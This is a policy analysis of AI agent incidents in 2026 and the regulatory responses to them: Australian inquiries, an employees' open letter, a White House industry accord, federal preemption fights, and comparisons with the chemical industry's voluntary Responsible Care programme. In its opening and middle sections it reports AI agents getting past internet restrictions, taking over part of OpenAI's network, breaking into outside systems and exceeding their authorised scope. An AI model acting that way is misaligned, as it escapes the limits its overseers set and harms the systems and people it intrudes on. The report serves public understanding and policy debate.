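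The companies lost time to these pauses, which no regulator had ordered. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and OpenAI's pause did not prevent another failure. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the new pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

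A few days later OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is stronger evidence for internal teams than the pauses are, since staff found the problem before release and the company gave up a planned launch. It is still hard to say how much the tests alone achieved. *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Știrile ProTV report relaying the BBC, notes that the delay came only days after the Australian breach became public, when releasing an unreliable agent would have been unusually embarrassing.

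### The official inquiries

Australia has held two inquiries that cover the Medicare breach. One was by the parliamentary committee on AI that questioned Kwon, whose chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". The other was a rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the review was to examine whether Australia's laws, reporting channels and penalties were fit for incidents involving AI. Services Australia helped conduct the review, even though the agency's own handling of OpenAI's email was part of the incident.

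The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore knows the proposed remedies but not the official account of what went wrong. Most of the detail about the government's delays comes from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

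News reports differ on how firm the remedies are. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will make companies report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It also wants a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and it is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

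American inquiries had also begun by then. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported later that month that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed an investigation of several AI companies.

### What a reporting law would have changed

A duty to report the Hugging Face attack would have changed little if the deadline had run from 20 July, because OpenAI told Hugging Face that day. An earlier trigger might have mattered more. On 5 July, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken over part of the company's own network. If a law had required OpenAI to report this within five days, the report would have been due on 10 July, a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With a 15-day limit, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.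 Even a report within five days would have helped only if officials had spotted within a day what OpenAI's own responders had missed.

In the Medicare case, a five-day limit would have removed at least 24 of the 83 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found. A duty to monitor agents, which OpenAI asked California for in August, is aimed at that part of the delay. Meeting that duty would still depend on the company's own staff and equipment. OpenAI's review of past runs covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. The staff who run the review supply the facts, and a legal deadline would make the company share them sooner, so internal safety teams and regulation complement each other.

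OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, partly because it searched its past records, and it has had to apologise publicly for some of what it found. Like SB 53, a new reporting law could discourage such searches. The Australian government seems to have noticed this problem, since HeadTopics reports that companies that disclose incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The number of incidents a company discloses depends partly on how thoroughly it searches, so it is a poor measure of whose agents are the most dangerous.

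## The employees' letter and the White House accord of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter asking the US government for help. Two months later, the leaders of six companies met President Trump and signed a one-page promise to police themselves. By early December Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI safety, and it is unclear whether these insiders had made such a law more or less likely.

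They could have affected its chances in several ways. People tend to believe experts who warn about their own product. But these experts can also reassure the public that someone competent is in charge, and when they ask for regulation, opponents can accuse them of trying to hold back competitors. Employees may also say less to protect their jobs.

### What the letter asked for

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints it in full. The signers reasoned that the leading companies might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. Society might need to slow development to give security and oversight time to improve, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore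 asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The letter asked the government for tools to use if a slowdown in AI development ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some of the press mistook this for a request to slow down now. CNN's Hadas Gold, for example, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The government could grant the letter's request by paying for research on how to verify an international agreement, without requiring any company to change anything.

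The signers did not ask for a mandate either. Five days earlier, two members of the House of Representatives had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. The letter mentions none of these, though Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for stronger domestic transparency in his own statement. He thought the public and policymakers could not make democratic decisions about AI without the information they needed.

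### Whose view the letter expressed

Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi quotes, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee totals include people in sales, recruitment and other jobs, so the share of researchers who signed may be much higher. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324 signers. Most employees still did not sign, perhaps because they disagreed or had not seen the letter.

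Many of the signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also discussed with the White House the need to pace AI.

The letter was therefore partly a statement by management. An Anthropic employee who signed it was agreeing with the chief executive and took little risk, unlike the 37 people who contradicted their employers over SB 1047. This makes the signatures weaker evidence of what staff think independently, but it also makes the letter harder to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy researchers.

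Both companies endorsed the letter, but neither set a date, offered money or promised to slow down. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic wrote that its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

Some employees called for much more than their employers did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI signer, who uses the name viemccoy, opposed stopping but wanted institutions that could coordinate a change of pace. All three supported the same request, so a legislator could not tell from the signatures which of these policies the staff preferred.

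### Did their jobs limit what they said?

Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter was "softpedaling". Its opening describes a better future as "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20% and others at over 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge's safety would close it. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because readers could take it to mean today's hacking incidents when many signers had human extinction in mind. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and was needed to get so many signatures.

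The mild wording doesn't prove that employees were afraid to say more. The text had to suit people who disagreed about the risks, and Gao and Carroll were much blunter under their own names while working for OpenAI. Staff have also publicly opposed their employers' plans. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a call for limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

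There is stronger evidence that employment keeps people from disclosing specific facts about a company than that it keeps them from sharing opinions about AI in general. When 13 current and former employees asked for a "right to warn" in 2024, they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, and six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The problem persisted in 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Legislators could have used those warnings in the spring, but the warnings became public only in September.

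Resigning frees an employee from some of these pressures. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. A resignation gets attention because the person gives up a job to make the point. But legislators then lose a witness with current knowledge of the company, and the company loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

### The companies ask for rules

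Amodei's public position became more demanding over the year. In January he wrote that transparency legislation was "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He did not think politics was keeping up with AI, which in four years had gone from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

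In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei distinguished letting in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could do alone, from coordination between companies and cooperation between countries, which it could not. He asked for both kinds of joint action and had also called for mandatory testing, so he was not presenting Anthropic's own safety work as sufficient.

Reuters reported that OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month. Its earlier proposal to Congress combined federal rules with preemption of state laws, so a legislator could accept OpenAI's expertise about the risks and still doubt that its preferred law would protect the public better than the state laws.

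AI companies that agree to slow their work may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Geoff Penington of OpenAI named this as an obstacle when he signed the letter. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Safety teams could advise their companies on when to slow down, but a joint slowdown might be lawful only if the government authorised it.

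### What the six companies signed

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now wants the government to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

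The signatories agreed to four layers of controls. Each company will monitor its models in training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems. It will "empower an internal team" to check that the monitoring works and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved.

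Three of the four layers are inside the company, and many frontier developers already had versions of them. The outside auditor is the main addition, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method and will instead meet regularly to set standards. A company that never hired an auditor would break its promise to the president, but it would break the law only in Illinois, starting in 2028.

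The accord also leaves out the letter's central concern, that the technology could move too fast even if every company had good controls. Its four layers cover whether a company can control its own models, and include nothing about slowing the industry down. The letter's signers had asked for government help because they thought companies could not solve that problem individually.

### Did officials offer the accord in place of a law?

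Administration officials came close to saying so. Trump praised the companies' self-policing and called the accord "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

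The accord's text is more cautious. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Crowell & Moring interprets this as not supporting immediate legislation. The signatories also promised to carry out the controls whether or not the law required them to, so opponents of legislation can argue that a law would add nothing.

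In their published remarks, the company leaders did not describe the accord as a replacement for law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Zuckerberg also wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. This is the clearest evidence in the American case of someone using companies' internal controls to reassure the public.

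Nearly all the leading American developers signed the accord, so it resembles the industry-wide promises that lowered support for strict rules the most in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But nobody seems to have measured support for an AI law just before and after the signing, so the accord's effect on public opinion is unknown.

The administration disliked AI regulation well before the accord. In a February letter to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate, the White House called HB 286 "unfixable" and said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

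Trump had already chosen a voluntary scheme in June, when he signed a cybersecurity order that asked companies to give the government access to advanced models before release. A draft had proposed 90 days of access, but Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order asked for only a month. According to a consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026), Trump postponed signing the stricter version after objections from industry, including Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final order.

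The accord therefore cannot have caused the administration's opposition to binding rules, though it may have made that position easier to defend after a summer of AI incidents. Basu writes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to those incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating voluntary commitments as permanent could lead to a decade of promises with "no enforceable accountability".

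### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic on the social network X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If he is right, the company's safety experts are part of a sales pitch, and their warnings should count for less.

The suspicion has some basis. Costly rules could work as the "moat" that Kimura described in California, and rules that slow everyone down would help preserve the leaders' position. Quartz reads Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". OpenAI's part in writing the July letter shows that a company can influence a document presented as its employees' view.

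But the charge doesn't fit the laws that have passed especially well. California, New York and Illinois place most of their duties on large developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A startup that builds products on someone else's model would usually have no duties as a frontier developer.

Many of the industry's representatives have also fought regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed Connecticut's broad AI law and asked the governor to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The CCIA's opposition is some evidence against the view that regulation greatly benefits established companies.

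The accord is open to a similar complaint, because the companies it covers will meet to write the standards. Cofone (2026) had already argued in June, in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that AI providers were increasingly setting the standards that others use to measure the providers' systems. Sacks praised the accord, even though a few large companies writing their own rules is at least as good an example of regulatory capture as Anthropic supporting a state law that someone else enforces.

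It is hard to tell whether the charge turned anyone against a law. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so some of Trump's supporters may be more suspicious of a bill because Anthropic backs it. The Utah case suggests that the administration would have opposed such bills anyway. The White House called the Utah bill unfixable even though its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican state representative. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary, though it is unclear how many people based their vote on AI.

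### Political spending on both sides

People in the industry have also funded candidates with opposing views on regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, had started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

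These figures show that "the industry" had no single position, but they predate the main months of the campaign, so they do not settle which side spent more in the end. Brockman contributed personally, not on OpenAI's behalf, just as Gao's call for a slowdown was not OpenAI's policy. An OpenAI safety researcher who wanted a strict law was working for a company whose president had helped fund the other side.

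### The fight over state laws

The companies' call for national rules matters partly because federal preemption could remove duties that California, New York and Illinois have already created. Several people in Washington have tried to bring about preemption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the main attempts since December 2025.

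| Date | Who acted | Proposal or action | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate | Vote on a 10-year ban on state AI laws | Removed from a budget bill, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump | Task force to sue states, and loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | No court ruling that settles the matter |
| March 2026 | White House | "Minimally burdensome national standard" | A proposal to Congress |
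| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Draft bill with audits and a three-year freeze on state laws | Rejected by House Democrats within hours |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Open to public comment in July |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan | FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties in three areas | Trahan is rewriting it |

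The June draft would require developers to undergo audits twice a year and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making their own rules for AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It satisfied few of the people it was meant to satisfy. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down.

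The FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of state frontier AI laws and of Fiefia's bill. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed.

Suppose Congress requires an audit every two years, one state wants an audit every year and another wants none. The July version would prevent the first state from introducing its yearly audit. A floor would allow it, and developers in the second state would still need an audit every two years. A floor is harder to apply if one state requires more frequent audits but exempts more companies, because somebody has to decide whether its law is more protective overall.

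CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, wants one national standard because differing state definitions and duties are costly for companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC thought Congress should match the strongest state protections. Schruers has a fair point about cost, but a company's safety staff could use much the same tests and records for several states, so the extra cost for frontier developers may be modest.

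### After the midterm elections

After the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Officials from intelligence, trade, defence and personnel agencies lead it, and they have 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump has also considered a 10-member committee on AI safety but has not explained what it would do.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. AI was evidently still a political issue five weeks after the signing of the accord. But the poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion about how a company tests its models.

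More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after AI incidents. Democrats have signalled that they will examine what companies disclose about safety incidents. In such inquiries, legislators could question the internal teams directly and would then depend less on what executives choose to publish.

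Trahan's rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The July signers had warned about the danger of such systems, and this overlap is the best sign that their warning may have influenced a bill. It is not conclusive, because Amodei's essay, the agent incidents and the election all came between the letter and the rewrite, and Trahan had already proposed audits in June.

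The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January. Obernolte, its Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, so Trahan may go ahead without him. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump.

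## Voluntary safety programmes in the chemical industry

AI companies' voluntary promises are too recent for anyone to measure how much harm they prevent. The American chemical industry has a longer record. Its main trade association adopted a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1989, and federal law has required chemical plants to report their toxic releases since 1987. Economists have used those reports to compare companies that joined the programme with those that did not.

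### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for those who lived within a few miles of a plant, people did not distinguish individual companies from the industry, so a careful company could do little by itself to win back their trust.

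The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, products after sale, and emergency planning with neighbours. They required companies to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but set no targets. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper.

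An AI company's safety framework is similar because in-house experts apply rules whose limits the company chooses. Responsible Care also had few outside checks at first. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

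The programme still spread, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States it also became stricter. In 2002 a defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders now verified members' security measures (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). King later said that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

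### The laws of the same period

The industry adopted the programme partly in the hope of avoiding regulation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this among the association's stated reasons. Basta, writing for a trade magazine that admired Responsible Care, repeats the argument that the industry had to act quickly "to head off an avalanche of regulation". Nash compared the environmental codes of several American trade associations and found that they appear in industries that the public and the government already distrust.

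Congress passed laws regulating the chemical industry both before and after the industry adopted Responsible Care, its voluntary safety programme, in the United States. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which manufacturing plants report how much of each listed chemical they release (*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*). In 1990, a year after the industry adopted Responsible Care, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. One new section required plants with large stocks of dangerous substances to plan for accidents, and others led to rules requiring plants to match the pollution controls of the best performers in their category.

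Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, treat the accident-planning section and Responsible Care as closely related because both require managers to assess risks and write plans, but neither prescribes any technology. During the 1990s, 14 states also passed laws that required plants to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals.

Responsible Care therefore did not stop legislators from regulating the industry, though it might have weakened these laws or prevented others. The order of events suggests that a disaster can matter more than an industry's promises. Bhopal led to both the 1986 act and the voluntary programme, much as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face led to both calls for new laws and the White House accord.

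### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity, using the amounts at which the government requires companies to report a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally release, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that amount.

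Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. On the scale King and Lenox used, the average member's relative performance improved by 0.045 less per year than a comparable non-member's, about a ninth of a standard deviation. In another comparison, of the whole industry before and after 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about two.

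King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care helped poor performers avoid scrutiny. When every member displays the same commitment, customers and campaigners find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, so careless companies face less pressure to change. King and Lenox also offered an explanation more favourable to the programme. It might have led non-members to improve by drawing the attention of regulators and campaigners to them.

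The evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had little power to detect an effect. Members might also have reported their releases more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that membership did not make companies improve faster. The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade.

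The hardest problem for such studies is selection, because companies choose whether to join. If companies join because they find it difficult to cut their pollution, a simple comparison will make the programme look less effective than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001.

The researchers looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant whose pollution they were measuring. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strict local rules in New Jersey and has to clean up its plant there. Joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow less, and because the whole company joins at once, its Louisiana plant would become a member too. The New Jersey rules give Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from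 membership. This reasoning fails if Dow copies its new equipment from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one. Statistical tests did not reveal this problem, but they cannot rule it out.

Without this correction, pollution per employee was about 20% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants. With it, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5%, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of company that joined. Some versions of the analysis still found that membership raised pollution per employee by 7 to 9%. The programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of members' plants.

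The published version of the study, which used more plants and somewhat different methods, found a worse result for the programme. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimates depend on the sample and the method, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But neither version found that the programme led the average member to cut its pollution.

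### Accidents were different

The same two economists then studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), using data on 2,963 plants and a similar correction for selection. This time the programme appeared to make members' plants safer.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, while toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, carrying out a safety plan usually pays for itself, but a pollution plan often does not. A voluntary programme that spreads good practice can achieve a lot when companies already want the result, but it has little power to make them act against their interests.

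AI can harm both the company that develops it and other people. When OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's network, OpenAI had an obvious interest in stopping them. If a stranger uses a model to make a biological weapon, almost all the harm falls on other people, although the developer might face lawsuits and public anger. The chemical industry's record suggests that voluntary safety work will protect more reliably against harm to the companies themselves than against harm to others.

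### When the law requires a plan

The state planning laws are a useful comparison because they required much the same thing as Responsible Care's pollution code. A plant had to review its production process and set its own goals and procedures, and the state did not tell it how much pollution to cut. The main difference was that plants covered by the laws could not opt out.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. Plants under a planning law cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to use less of a chemical. Bennear also examined whether plants reported fewer chemicals. A plant has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a certain amount, so it can look cleaner by dropping just below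 the threshold.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study, estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11 to 15% at nearly 6,500 facilities. The programmes are described as voluntary because they did not require plants to cut pollution, though they could require them to file plans or reports.

These results suggest that planning works better when the law requires it, but the comparison is imperfect. Bennear studied manufacturing in general, while the research on Responsible Care covered only chemical plants. States that pass such laws may also have more determined regulators or residents who complain more. The results offer some reassurance about SB 53, which also makes large developers write plans without prescribing their contents. However, they cannot show how a similar law would work for risks that can't be measured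 in pounds, as chemical releases can.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when industrial facilities keep a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Self-policing therefore seems to work worst at the facilities that most need it, and Short and Toffel conclude that it "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

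King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with a successful programme in the nuclear power industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The institute could not close a plant, but it could report its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. However, cooperation was easier for nuclear operators than it is for AI companies, because the nuclear industry was small and faced little competition.

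### How a promise can forestall a law

Even a programme that companies adopt to avoid regulation can benefit the public. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a campaign for regulation as a new competitor entering a market. Just as an established company sometimes keeps a competitor out by making entry unprofitable, companies in the model prevent a campaign by giving the public enough of what it wants that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

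In a simplified version with invented figures, a law would cut pollution by 100 units. Each unit cut is worth $1 million to the public and costs the companies $500,000. A campaign for the law would cost the public $30 million and would certainly succeed. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns, gets the law and ends up $70 million better off.

If the companies voluntarily cut 75 units, the law would add only 25 more, worth $25 million, so a $30 million campaign for it would cost more than it gained. The public gains $75 million instead of $70 million, and the companies spend $37.5 million instead of $50 million. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses.

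The smallest cut that prevents a campaign depends on how much the campaign would cost:

| Cost of a campaign | Public's net gain from the law | Voluntary cut needed to prevent a campaign | Companies' cost under the law | Companies' cost if they act first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | $90 million | 90 units | $50 million | $45 million |
| $30 million | $70 million | 70 units | $50 million | $35 million |
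| $60 million | $40 million | 40 units | $50 million | $20 million |
| $120 million | No campaign | None | No law | Nothing |

The companies act only because the public could get a law passed without them. As campaigning becomes harder, the companies can offer less, and when it becomes too expensive, they offer nothing. If Congress used federal preemption to bar states from regulating AI and set no standard of its own, campaigners would lose their easiest route to a law, and AI companies would lose one of their reasons to do voluntary safety work.

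Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory with data on toxic releases. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases in response. The measure is indirect, since conservation groups can also organise boycotts or sue polluters. But the finding supports the general idea that companies do more when they expect regulation, boycotts or lawsuits.

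### What the happy result depends on

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* finds a Pareto improvement only under certain conditions, and only when the cost of influencing policy is counted. In the example, the law prevents more pollution than the voluntary cut, and the public is better off with the voluntary cut only because it saves the cost of the campaign. If a small group of donors would have paid the $30 million, everyone else would have preferred the law.

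The public also has to know what the companies have done. Suppose they cut 20 units but convince people that they have cut 75. The public then gives up a campaign that would have left it $70 million better off and gains only $20 million. Responsible Care came close to this in its early years, because members reported their progress to their own association and no outsider checked it. The Toxics Release Inventory eventually allowed King and Lenox to compare members' promises with their pollution. The disclosure law behind the inventory, which came out of the same disaster as Responsible Care, thus helped to expose the voluntary programme's weakness.

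The companies' promise must also last. Once they have acted, campaigners may run out of money or move on to other causes, and reviving the campaign could cost more than the original did. The companies could then quietly do less. Repealing a law takes a public vote, whereas Anthropic needed only a decision by its own governing bodies to withdraw its general pledge to pause.

Finally, the people who would be harmed must be able to campaign and must understand the danger, because if they underestimate it, a small voluntary step will satisfy them. Residents near a chemical plant can look up its releases and complain to their representatives, but someone in another country who might die in an epidemic cannot vote in California and may not know that a model's biological tests were too easy.

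### Are people too easily satisfied?

Experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz bear on that last condition. They cover six issues, each with a shallow and a deep version of the industry's promise (2018, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*). In simulations based on these experiments, a shallow promise from the whole industry had about four-fifths of the political effect of a deep one, so a company that cared only about avoiding a law would have little reason to promise more.

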